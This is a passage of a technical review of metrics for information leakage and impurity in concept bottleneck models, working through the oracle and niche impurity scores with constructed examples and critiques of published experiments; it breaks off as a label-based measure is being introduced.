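# Metrics for leakage and impurity in concept representations

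## Concept bottlenecks, leakage and the quantities the scores are built from

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage predicts properties that people have named and annotated beforehand, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second stage predicts the final label, such as the bird's species, using only those predictions. CBMs are attractive because a person can inspect the predicted properties. If the model mistakes a crow for a raven, that person can correct the wrong property and see whether the label changes.

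The bottleneck of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) often carries more information than the concepts it is meant to represent. Researchers call this extra information *leakage* when it helps to predict the label or other concepts. They use *impurity* for cases where a predicted concept reveals something different about the annotated concepts than its true value does. Researchers usually evaluate a CBM by the accuracy of its concept predictions, but this accuracy can be perfect even when the bottleneck carries a lot of extra information, so several groups have proposed separate scores to measure it.

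### A bird classifier and its variants

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out the version that most later work builds on. One of its two test cases was CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes/no attributes as the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes how these attributes split a property like wing colour into separate entries, such as "has_wing_color_red" and "has_wing_color_brown".

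A neural network g takes a photograph x and outputs one number per attribute. These numbers are the predicted concepts, ĉ₁ to ĉ₁₁₂, and the annotated values are the true concepts, c₁ to c₁₁₂. A second function f (for the birds, a single linear layer) takes the predicted concepts and outputs a species, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). To intervene, a person replaces some ĉᵢ with the value they know to be correct and runs f again.

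The original attribute annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. All photographs of a species therefore have the same attribute labels.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and never sees g's output until test time. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from what g produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

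label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

so that mistakes about the species also change how g predicts concepts. The weight λ was 0.01 for the birds. The species error came to 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for an ordinary network without concept training. The concept error hardly moved: 3.4%, 3.4% and 3.1%. So joint training bought about four points of species accuracy at no visible cost in the concepts. That is what one would expect if g had started to pass species information through the concept scores, though it isn't proof, since the joint model's concepts were also slightly more accurate.

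CBMs differ in what exactly f receives. Suppose g is 93% confident that a bird has black wings:

| Variant | What the label predictor receives for "black wings" |
|---|---|
| Hard | 1 |
| Soft | 0.93 |
| Logit | 2.59, the unbounded score that the sigmoid function turns into 0.93 |
| Embedding | a vector, 0.93 × v⁺ + 0.07 × v⁻ |

Koh and colleagues used the logit form for their sequential and joint bird models. Differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier for g to use in this form than in the soft one. For example, the probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9.

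*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the embedding form. The network computes two vectors per concept from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability. An intervention sets the probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Since both vectors depend on the photograph, the selected one can still differ between two birds with the same true value for the concept. The vectors are designed to give the model extra capacity where the concept list is too short to predict the label.

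### How a correct prediction carries a second message

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez give a simple example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A soft CBM has to tell cats from dogs, and its concepts include "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true values of these two concepts don't distinguish them. But g computes its concept probabilities from the photograph, so it can output, say, 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail when the animal is a cat, and swap the two numbers for a dog. Then f can identify the species by checking which number is larger, even though both probabilities are far above 0.5 and both concept predictions are correct.

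Joint training strongly favors this. Suppose g would otherwise output 0.93 for both concepts. Lowering one of them to 0.91 raises the concept loss by log₂(0.93/0.91), or about 0.03 bits per photograph, but it lets f go from a 50% guess to certainty, which lowers the task loss by one bit. With λ at 0.01, as in the bird model, the weighted increase in concept loss is only about 0.0003 bits, so the reduction in task loss is more than three thousand times as large.

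Some of the surplus remains without joint training, when g is not trained on the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, attribute it to the geometry of the concept classifier, and in their experiments with handwritten digits, label predictors used it. A concept probability depends on how far the input lies from the decision surface, the boundary at which the classifier switches from "absent" to "present". Two pictures of black-winged birds at different distances from this boundary get different probabilities, and the distances reflect other differences between the pictures.

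Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, built an extreme case by hand in which the spare digits of each concept's output encode all the other concepts. They took five binary concepts and wrote each 1 as a number between 0.95 and 1 and each 0 as a number between 0 and 0.05. For each concept, the other four have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, so the researchers divided each range into 16 slots, about 0.003 wide, and drew the number from the slot that matched the current combination. Any one of the five outputs then determines all five concepts, but a person who reads 0.97 sees only that one concept is confidently marked as present.

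Concept accuracy cannot detect any of this, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each ĉᵢ falls and ignores variation on either side. Koh and colleagues proposed it as the estimate of how well predicted and true concepts align. Low accuracy does show that the concepts don't mean what their names suggest, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that concept training makes each output *sufficient* for its concept, meaning that one can recover the concept from it, but not *minimal*, meaning that it holds nothing else. In the worst case, a single output could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss. In practice, trained models with nearly equal concept accuracy differ widely in leakage.

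Hard concepts limit leakage, but researchers disagree about whether they prevent it entirely. Havasi and colleagues treat hard CBMs as resilient to leakage, while Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random 0/1 concepts can capture a good deal about the data. If every 0/1 prediction equals its true concept, the predictions cannot carry any information beyond the true concepts. Predictions that contain errors can carry extra information, because the pattern of errors can depend on the label.

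For the birds, concept accuracy also depends on which annotations count as true. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority-vote attributes with each photograph's original annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. They may differ because a bird is facing away, or because a female lacks the plumage that most photographs of her species show. Yet the bird models of Koh and colleagues matched the majority-vote list about 97% of the time. To get that far above 82%, a model has to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Since every species has its own list, a model could even recognise the species by any means, output its list, and reach perfect concept accuracy without detecting a single attribute in the photograph.

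Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the per-photograph attributes alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy in identifying species, while published CBMs commonly exceed 70%. The researchers are right not to attribute the whole gap to leakage. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph, so the attributes contain errors, and an image can supply graded evidence that a yes/no attribute discards.

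### Entropy, mutual information, probes and AUC

The scores draw on a small stock of quantities. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

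If X and Y are fair bits that agree nine times in ten, the mutual information (MI) between them is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. MI does not depend on how far apart two values are. If g outputs 0.950 for one species and 0.951 for another, the two outputs count as fully distinct, although a small linear label predictor might barely be able to use the difference.

*Conditional mutual information* is the information that one variable gives about another when a third is already known:

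I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

Conditioning on Z can lower or raise the mutual information between X and Y. If Z is a copy of X, the conditional value is 0 because X adds nothing to Z. If X and Z are independent fair bits and Y = X XOR Z, which is 1 when the two differ, then X alone gives 0 bits about Y but gives 1 bit once Z is known. Much of the disagreement among leakage scores comes from this second case.

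The probabilities in these formulas are unknown for a real CBM, because the predicted concepts are continuous and there may be a hundred of them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate entropy by training a classifier and averaging −log p over test examples, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. If the classifier always gives the correct species a probability of one quarter, the estimate is 2 bits.

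A *probe* is a separate classifier trained on a representation to test what can be predicted from it. Suppose that, among black-winged birds, ĉ₁ is 0.85 for males and 0.95 for females. A probe with a threshold of 0.90 then separates the sexes without error, but it could not do so from the rounded values, which are all 1. A probe that succeeds shows that the representation contains the information, but a failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might have succeeded.

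Many scores report a probe's success as an *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two positives get 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives get 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues used AUC as an early purity test on concepts that were independent by design. A clean output should predict its own concept with an AUC near 1 and every other concept with one near 0.5. Only the second half of the test can detect leakage, because the AUC of ĉ₁ for c₁ is 1 whenever all positives score above all negatives, whatever else their values encode.

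### What a score has to settle

A leakage score built from these quantities must specify what the surplus information is about. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the usual two definitions. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label than its true concept does, I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y). Interconcept leakage occurs when it carries more information about some other annotated concept, I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) likewise has one score for the label and another for relations between concepts. The quantity that Almudévar and colleagues minimise in training is broader. It is the information a concept's representation holds about the whole input once the concept is known, including information about the lighting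 or the background.

The scores also need a baseline, which can rarely be zero because true concepts must predict the label to be useful, and they usually predict one another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) show that the CUB attributes are highly correlated, so they compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the other concepts with how much its true concept reveals about them.

For the label, the baseline can be either the single true concept cᵢ or all true concepts together. Makonnen and colleagues use all true concepts and measure I(y; ĉ | c), the label information that remains in the predicted concepts once the true ones are known. The two baselines give different results whenever the prediction for one concept, c₁, also encodes a second annotated concept, c₂. The extra label information then counts as leakage relative to c₁ alone, but not relative to c₁ and c₂ together.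 The larger baseline can also make leakage undetectable. In the majority-vote bird data, the true concepts identify the species, so H(y | c) is zero and the measure is zero for every model, however much it leaks.

The definition of a score must also specify whether to evaluate the predicted concepts one at a time or together. Two outputs can each show no leakage alone but leak information when combined. Checking combinations takes a lot of computation because 112 attributes make 6,216 pairs and about 5 × 10³³ subsets. In practice, a score covers single concepts, pairs, or one or a few large groups, and it can miss leakage in other combinations.

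None of these choices determines whether the surplus is harmful. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign. When the concept list omits something the label depends on, a model that passes on only the listed concepts cannot be accurate, and he maintains that a suitably trained leaky model can still respond well to interventions. On that view, a high score measures only how much surplus there is, and removing the surplus needs a separate justification.

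### Four constructed encodings

Four small examples, constructed for this text rather than taken from trained models, show how these choices differ. All bits in them are fair and mutually independent. The bits c₁, c₂ and, in example D, c₃ are annotated concepts. The bits u and r are unannotated facts about the input.

| Encoding | Label y | ĉ₁ reveals | ĉ₂ reveals | ĉ₃ reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
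| A | c₁ OR c₂ | c₁ and c₂ | c₂ | – |
| B | c₁ XOR u | c₁ and u | c₂ | – |
| C | u | c₁ and r | c₂ and r XOR u | – |
| D | c₃ | c₁ and r | c₂ and r XOR c₃ | c₃ |

In A, ĉ₁ is 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95 when (c₁, c₂) is 00, 01, 10 and 11, respectively, so c₁ moves the output by 0.8 and c₂ moves it by 0.1. The impure outputs in B, C and D follow the same pattern, each with its own second bit. A pure output is 0.1 when its concept is absent and 0.9 when it is present. Concept accuracy is 100% in all four encodings.

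In **A**, ĉ₁ also serves as a copy of c₂. A label predictor can therefore work out y from ĉ₁ alone and ignore ĉ₂, in which case a user who changes ĉ₂ to test its effect sees no change in the predicted label. The outputs still carry no label information beyond what the two true concepts provide together. The concept loss would not reveal the impurity either, since it averages 0.154 bits per prediction for the impure ĉ₁ and 0.152 for a pure output at 0.1 and 0.9.

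**B** is similar to the cats and dogs example. The label depends on u, which the concept list leaves out, so the true concepts predict y no better than chance. The hidden bit in ĉ₁ encodes u. Alone, u doesn't predict y either, but ĉ₁ also encodes c₁, and the two together determine y. A user who reads "c₁ present" sees the same reading with both labels, and if she overwrites ĉ₁ with a plain 0 or 1, she also deletes u.

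**C** splits the label information between two outputs. The extra bit in ĉ₁ is r, a coin flip unrelated to the label or to any concept. The extra bit in ĉ₂ is r XOR u, which is also a coin flip to anyone who doesn't know r. Neither output alone reveals anything about the label or the other concept, but XORing the two extra bits cancels r and leaves u, which is the label. A trained network is unlikely to learn such a clean split, since writing u into one output is easier. C is the limiting case of information spread over several outputs.

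**D** uses the same split to hide c₃, an annotated concept that ĉ₃ already encodes in full. The label predictor therefore gets no new information, only a second copy of c₃ spread over two outputs named for other concepts. If it relies on that copy, the label will not change when a user sets ĉ₃ to the opposite value.

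## The oracle and niche impurity scores

The oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS) measure the information that the predicted concepts contain about the annotated concepts, without using the label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues started from the AUC test of Mahinpei and colleagues, which assumes that concepts are independent, but real concepts rarely are. For example, black wings and black tails tend to occur in the same birds, so even a flawless output for "black wings" predicts "black tail" fairly well.

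The oracle impurity score (OIS) accounts for correlations between the true concepts by measuring how well they predict one another and comparing this with how well the predicted concepts predict them. Because it examines each output separately, it misses information that several outputs hold only jointly. The niche impurity score (NIS) covers that information, but it has no baseline from the true concepts, which makes its values much harder to interpret.

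### The purity matrix and OIS

OIS starts from a table of AUCs called the *purity matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is the held-out AUC of a probe trained to predict the annotated concept cⱼ from the single output ĉᵢ. The diagonal entries measure how well each output predicts its own concept, and the rest measure how well it predicts the other concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units as the probe. In their tests, making the layer larger hardly changed the scores. They train the probe for 25 epochs on 80% of the model's test set and compute the AUC on the remaining 20%. Each entry is a rough stand-in for the mutual information between ĉᵢ and cⱼ. They preferred AUC because it is easy to compute, has fixed bounds and also works when a concept's representation is a vector, as in embedding models.

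The same procedure with the true value cᵢ in place of ĉᵢ gives a second matrix, the baseline or "oracle". With the 112 bird attributes, each matrix takes 12,544 probes. For encoding A, where ĉ₁ encodes both concepts, ideal probes (ones that find whatever information is there) give these AUCs:

| Probe's input | AUC for c₁ | AUC for c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ĉ₁ | 1 | 1 |
| ĉ₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| c₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
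| c₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The upper two rows are the purity matrix of the outputs, π(ĉ), and the lower two are that of the true concepts, π(c). They differ in one entry. From ĉ₁ a probe can predict c₂ perfectly, while the true c₁ gives no better than a guess. The score condenses all such differences into one number:

OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ) − π(c)‖.

Here k is the number of concepts, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A, the OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. AUCs normally lie between 0.5 and 1, so no difference exceeds 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. Dividing the norm by k gives the root mean square of the entries, so the OIS is twice the typical AUC difference. An OIS of 10% therefore means that the AUCs are typically off by 0.05.

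Encodings B, C and D all have an OIS of 0. In B, the extra bit in ĉ₁ is u, which is unannotated and so has no column in the matrix. In C and D, the extra bit in any single output is a coin flip unrelated to every concept, so a probe that receives one output at a time cannot use it to predict any concept.

Squaring the differences discards their sign, so a high OIS doesn't necessarily indicate leakage. Suppose two concepts are independent, ĉ₁ is clean and ĉ₂ is pure noise. The AUC of ĉ₂ for its own concept drops from 1 to 0.5, and OIS is 0.5, exactly as in A, even though nothing has leaked and the model has only failed to learn c₂. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intend this, since they describe the score as covering undesired information "that is encoded, or lacking". This is a defensible notion of impurity, but telling the two causes apart requires looking at the matrix, where leakage makes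 off-diagonal entries too large and poor learning makes diagonal entries too small.

Random error in the AUCs also raises OIS. A finite test set makes each AUC slightly too high or too low, and because OIS squares these errors, they add up instead of canceling. With 300 positive and 300 negative test cases, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.024. Errors of that size in the differences give a perfectly pure representation an OIS of about 5%. Adding concepts doesn't lower this score, because each new entry has its own error.

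Adding more concepts dilutes the effect of a real leak on OIS. If one output encodes one other, independent concept and everything else is clean, OIS is 1/k, where k is the number of concepts. This gives 50% with two concepts but 0.9% with 112. Even an output that encoded all 111 other concepts would raise OIS to only about 9%, provided the rest were clean. The bird data can therefore have a low OIS even if a few concepts are badly contaminated.

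### NIS

NIS is designed for cases like D, whose outputs ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ each appear pure but together determine c₃. Testing every combination of outputs is infeasible with a hundred concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use correlation to choose which combinations to test.

For each annotated concept cⱼ, they compute the absolute Pearson correlation between cⱼ and every output. They then pick a threshold β. The outputs whose correlation with cⱼ exceeds β form the *niche* of cⱼ, the group that one would expect to carry information about it. The test is whether a classifier can predict cⱼ from the outputs *outside* the niche. Its AUC should be 0.5 if those outputs hold nothing about cⱼ. The choice of β is arbitrary, so NIS averages over all of them:

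NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σⱼ AUCⱼ(β) dβ,

where AUCⱼ(β) is the AUC for cⱼ from outside its niche at threshold β. In practice they use 21 values of β from 0 to 1, and a classifier with two hidden layers of 20 units.

In A, the output ĉ₁ has a correlation of 0.99 with c₁ and 0.12 with c₂, while ĉ₂ has a correlation of 0 with c₁ and 1 with c₂. When β is below 0.12, both outputs belong to the niche of c₂, so no outputs remain outside it to predict c₂ and the AUC is 0.5. When β is above 0.12, ĉ₁ falls outside the niche, and its small signal about c₂ is enough to recover c₂ with an AUC of 1. The average over β is 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 1 = 0.94. For c₁, only ĉ₂ lies outside the niche for almost the whole range of β, and it contains no information about c₁, so the average is 0.50. NIS is the mean of the two averages, 0.72.

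In D, neither ĉ₁ nor ĉ₂ correlates with c₃, so both stay outside its niche at every threshold. Together they predict c₃ with an AUC of 1. The other two concepts contribute 0.50 each, so NIS is 0.67.

| Encoding | What the outputs hide | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a copy of c₂ in ĉ₁ | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| B | the unannotated bit u in ĉ₁ | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | u, split over ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | a copy of c₃, split over ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ | 0 | 0.67 |

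(With the 21-point grid, the NIS values come out up to 0.01 higher. The grid includes β = 1, which no correlation can exceed, so at that one point every output counts as outside the niche.)

NIS detects the split copy in D that OIS misses. Neither score detects anything in B or C, even though the label depends on u in both.

#### One classifier or many

The NIS values in the table assume that a new classifier is trained for each set of outputs outside the niche. The published definition leaves unclear whether this is right. It describes a classifier f with some of its inputs masked, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe training a single helper classifier for NIS but on the order of k² for OIS. This suggests one network, trained once on all the outputs and then tested with some of them masked. Taken literally, the definition masks the outputs outside the niche, which would leave the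 classifier with only those inside it, but this is presumably a mistake. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, restate the definition with a classifier that receives only the remaining outputs, which is more consistent with training a separate classifier for each set.

Masking and retraining can give very different scores. Suppose one trains a single network on both outputs of A. The network can easily predict c₂ from ĉ₂, so it may not learn to use the faint copy in ĉ₁. When ĉ₂ is masked, its prediction for c₂ may then become a constant, with an AUC of 0.5. In that case, NIS falls from 0.72 to about 0.50 and no longer shows the leak. NIS with masking therefore measures whether a classifier *happened to use* the outside outputs, while NIS with retraining measures whether those outputs hold the information. A paper that reports NIS should specify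 which version it computed.

#### The missing baseline

An NIS of 0.5 indicates purity only if the concepts are independent. Suppose c₁ and c₂ agree in 80% of cases, giving a correlation of 0.6, and both outputs are pure. For β above 0.6, the output for the other concept lies outside the niche and predicts the target with an AUC of 0.8 because the concepts are correlated. The NIS is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, even though neither output is impure.

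Correlation between concepts also makes NIS less sensitive to leakage. If ĉ₁ also encodes c₂, as in A, NIS rises only from 0.62 to 0.64, whereas the same complete copy of c₂ changed the score by 0.22 when the concepts were independent. A somewhat smaller change is reasonable because c₁ already reveals part of c₂, so there is less left to leak. But OIS, which subtracts the true-concept matrix, still rises from 0 to 0.20 in the correlated case.

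NIS has two other odd properties. First, a more obvious leak can get a *lower* score. Suppose ĉ₁ in A takes the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 instead of 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95. The copy of c₂ is now easier to read, but this also raises the correlation between ĉ₁ and c₂, so ĉ₁ stays in c₂'s niche up to a higher threshold and NIS drops from 0.72 to 0.68. Second, outputs of pure noise get 0.5, the best value, because no set of them predicts anything. OIS does penalise noise, and would be 0.71 with two concepts.

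A simple way to correct for the baseline would be to compute NIS for the true concepts as well and report the difference between the two scores. The published definition does not include this step.

### A pure and an impure representation built by hand

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to impurity by building two representations of known purity, both with perfect concept accuracy. The impure one is the extreme case with five concepts and 16 slots, in which the exact value of every output encodes all the other concepts. In the pure one, each output is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent, so its exact value within that range carries no information.

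The researchers drew 3,000 concept vectors and made the concepts mildly dependent. Each concept is the sign of a normally distributed variable, and any two of these variables have a correlation of 0.25, so two concepts agree in about 58% of cases.

They also computed four scores from *disentanglement learning*, a related field that trains networks to give each independent factor behind the data, such as an object's shape or position, its own output. These scores are SAP, the mutual information gap (MIG), R⁴ and DCI disentanglement. Higher is better for all four, while lower is better for OIS and NIS.

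| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| NIS | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| SAP | 48.74% | 48.83% |
| MIG | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| R⁴ | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The differences in OIS and NIS were statistically significant over five random draws, with p-values of 0.00007 and 0.003. Among the disentanglement scores, only DCI changed significantly, by half a percentage point.

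OIS clearly separates the two representations. The pure one scores 4.69%. The ideal value is 0, but random error in the AUCs would produce about this score on a test set of 600 vectors, a fifth of the data.

The NIS result is less impressive, with only six points between the two extremes of no leakage and as much leakage as possible. The pure representation's 66% comes mostly from the missing baseline. With ideal probes, the other four concepts together predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65, and a pure representation would get an NIS of about 62%. The impure representation's scores are far too low for the amount of information present. Ideal probes would give about 75% for OIS and 92% for NIS, so the small networks evidently extract only a fraction of what the slots contain.

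### Why the disentanglement scores barely moved

The construction of the four older scores mostly explains why they failed. In the impure representation, the extra information is encoded in tiny variations in the outputs. An output changes by about 0.95 when its own concept changes, but by less than 0.05 with the choice of slot, so the slots account for only about 0.1% of its variance.

For each concept, SAP finds the two outputs that predict it best and records the gap between their prediction scores. It commonly uses a linear predictor. A linear predictor of c₂ gains almost nothing from the slots of ĉ₁, so the leak doesn't change the gap. R⁴ uses a non-linear predictor but requires the prediction to work in both directions, from output to concept and from concept to output. The value of ĉ₁ depends almost entirely on c₁ and can hardly be predicted from c₂, so the backward requirement keeps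 R⁴ from detecting the leak.

DCI rates how important each output is for predicting each concept. A predictor of c₂ that has all five outputs available can get c₂ easily from ĉ₂, without using the faint copies of c₂ in the other outputs. DCI then gives those outputs almost no importance for c₂. NIS has the same weakness if one trains a single classifier and masks its inputs.

The MIG result is surprising because the score stayed at nearly 100% when it should have fallen to 0. MIG takes the two outputs with the highest mutual information with a concept and measures the gap between them. Mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart two values of a variable are, and in the impure representation every output determines every concept, so the true gap is zero.

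The cause is probably the histogram that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used to estimate mutual information, which sorts the outputs into 20 bins. If the bins are equally wide, each covers about 0.05, the same width as the band from 0 to 0.05 or the band from 0.95 to 1. All 16 slots of a band then fall in the same bin, so the estimate can't distinguish them. About 320 bins would have separated the slots and left an average of about 94 of the 3,000 vectors in each occupied bin.

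The researchers attribute the result to the sensitivity of mutual-information estimates to their settings, and take it as support for using a probe's AUC instead. Their explanation seems right, but the experiment compares a probe with only one histogram, which happened to be coarse, so it doesn't show that AUC is the better quantity.

The paper also raises more general objections to the older scores that don't depend on this experiment. They often require each concept to be represented by a single number, which rules out embedding models. Some need a way to generate new samples from chosen concept values. They also count any dependence between outputs as a defect, even though outputs that faithfully represent black wings and black tails ought to be correlated.

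### Trained models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then applied both scores to models trained on three artificial data sets. TabularToy has seven numerical inputs, computed from three hidden variables. The concepts are the signs of these variables, and the label records whether at least two are positive. The dSprites images show a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, with five concepts for shape, size, rotation and position. The 3dshapes images show coloured solids in a room and have six concepts. In each data set, the researchers could make the concepts dependent or independent. They trained every model five times.

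**Logits.** CBMs that pass on logits generally had higher impurity than CBMs that pass on probabilities, which fits the idea that unbounded scores can carry more extra information. Concept accuracy did not reveal this impurity. On a toy task with three independent concepts, a logit CBM and an otherwise identical probability CBM had nearly the same concept and label accuracy, but the logit model's outputs were correlated with one another. The exception was 3dshapes, where NIS did not distinguish the two kinds of model. The researchers suspect that the harder task forces both to spread information across their outputs.

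On TabularToy with independent concepts, OIS rose as either the concept predictor g or the label predictor f shrank while the other stayed at full size. It rose much more when g shrank. The proposed explanation is that a network with too little capacity has to use its concept outputs for information that doesn't belong there.

That may be so, but concept accuracy also fell. A small g that has learnt its concepts badly produces lower diagonal entries and a higher OIS without any leakage, and we would expect this effect to depend more on g than on f. Since the paper reports only the combined score for this experiment, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

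For dSprites, the researchers made a corrupted training set in which 75% of the images had a background shade specific to their label. A CBM trained on these images had higher label accuracy during validation than one trained on the clean images, and about the same concept accuracy. When tested on clean images, both models still predicted the concepts well, but the model from the corrupted set did badly on the label, even though the concepts fully determine the label in this data set. Its concept outputs had probably also encoded the background shade, and f had probably come to rely on that shade, which was missing from the clean images. Both OIS and NIS were markedly higher for this model.

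This experiment is the paper's best evidence for the scores, since they detected a fault that concept accuracy missed entirely. They could detect it because the label depends on the shape and on two other concepts, which are size and horizontal position for some shapes and rotation and vertical position for others. An output that encodes the background shade therefore carries information about three of the five concepts, and a probe can find it. If the shade were tied to something outside the concept list, the OIS would be 0, as with encoding B.

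**Concept whitening** (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces a normalisation layer with one that decorrelates the activations and aligns each with a named concept. Each concept gets a feature map, a grid of activations over the image, which one can keep whole or reduce to a single number. The full maps were more impure, as one would expect from a larger representation. The reduced version also did poorly, with an OIS at least as high as that of methods that, unlike concept whitening, don't learn from concept annotations.

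That result is disappointing for a method built to decorrelate concepts, but it is not paradoxical, because decorrelation removes only linear relations. In encoding D, the three outputs are uncorrelated with one another, yet two of them still determine the third.

**Methods without concept annotations.** The comparison also included two methods that discover concepts from the labels alone, completeness-aware concept discovery (CCD) and self-explaining neural networks (SENN), and four variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct their input. Their outputs are unnamed, so the researchers matched them to annotated concepts by repeatedly choosing the remaining pair with the highest AUC. Ordinary CBMs with probabilities had the lowest impurity on both scores. CCD and SENN had a higher OIS than some of the autoencoders, even though only CCD and SENN learned from the labels.

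High OIS values for CCD and SENN need careful interpretation. The paper reports that the outputs of these methods do not correspond well to the annotated concepts, which means low diagonal entries. Much of their measured impurity could be a mismatch between the concepts the methods discovered and those people had annotated.

The autoencoders show the opposite problem with NIS. Two of the four were weakly supervised, using pairs of images that share at least one factor. These two were less pure than the two unsupervised autoencoders by OIS, but purer by NIS. Their outputs as a whole also predicted the concepts less well, and a better NIS is not an advantage if it results from the representation containing less information.

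Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call both scores robust to correlated concepts because the ranking of methods stayed the same with and without correlation. This supports comparing models on the same data set, but it doesn't make an NIS of 65% on one data set comparable to 65% on another, where the concepts may be more strongly related.

### Use in papers of 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers measure leakage in other ways. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for CBMs, reports differences in mutual information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well predicted and true concepts predict the label. But Galliamov and colleagues use OIS and NIS as their direct measures of leakage.

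Their method adds a penalty to CBM training that limits how much information the concept outputs hold about the input. They test two versions of it on six kinds of CBM and three data sets: the CUB birds, AwA2 (37,322 images of 50 animal species) and aPY (images from 32 varied classes). They score each model with the full concept list, with a random half of the concepts removed, and with the half removed that has the most mutual information with the label. Missing concepts give a model more reason to leak, so the scores ought to rise. For the jointly trained soft CBM on the birds, they report these values, with the first version of the penalty on the right:

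| Concept list | OIS, plain | NIS, plain | OIS, with penalty | NIS, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.69% | 66.25% | 2.01% | 62.32% |
| Random half removed | 12.97% | 74.19% | 10.95% | 71.94% |
| Most informative half removed | 16.29% | 78.39% | 13.26% | 72.80% |

The scores move in the expected direction in every row and column. IntCEM, an embedding model trained with simulated interventions, has higher scores without the penalty, 8.74% and 75.41%, and the penalty lowers them to 6.15% and 69.96%. But the claim that leakage falls "in every scenario" is too strong. For the independently trained hard CBM on the birds, OIS with a random half removed rises slightly with the penalty, from 12.31% to 12.63%. For the same kind of model on AwA2, NIS with the most informative half removed rises from 64.18% to 67.23%.

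These reductions are harder to interpret. The drop in OIS from 4.69% to 2.01% means that the typical AUC difference shrinks from 0.023 to 0.010. Less leakage could cause this, but so could better concept learning, since concept accuracy rose slightly, from 95.6% to 96.1%. Galliamov and colleagues treat an NIS of 0.5 as no impurity, but the bird attributes are strongly correlated, so even a pure representation would score higher. Without the NIS of the true concepts, we can't tell how much of the 62% NIS is leakage.

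The reported numbers also have a problem. The plain soft CBM's full-list scores on the birds, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, are identical, including the error margins, to those Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published in 2023 for their hand-built pure representation, which used neither bird data nor a trained CBM. Two other models, the autoregressive and the probabilistic CBM, have identical baseline rows for the birds and for AwA2, including all six scores and their margins. Every mean score for aPY is within 0.1 percentage points of the same model's AwA2 score, although the two data sets have different images, classes and concepts.

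The paper explains none of this. The tables may contain copying errors, which need not affect the scores of the models with the penalty. But the reported reductions are differences from these baselines, so until someone recomputes them, the tables are weak evidence for how much the penalty reduces leakage.

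## Label information left over once all true concepts are known

OIS and NIS miss the hidden bit u in encodings B and C because they test only for annotated concepts. Makonnen and colleagues use the label as the target instead. Their measure is

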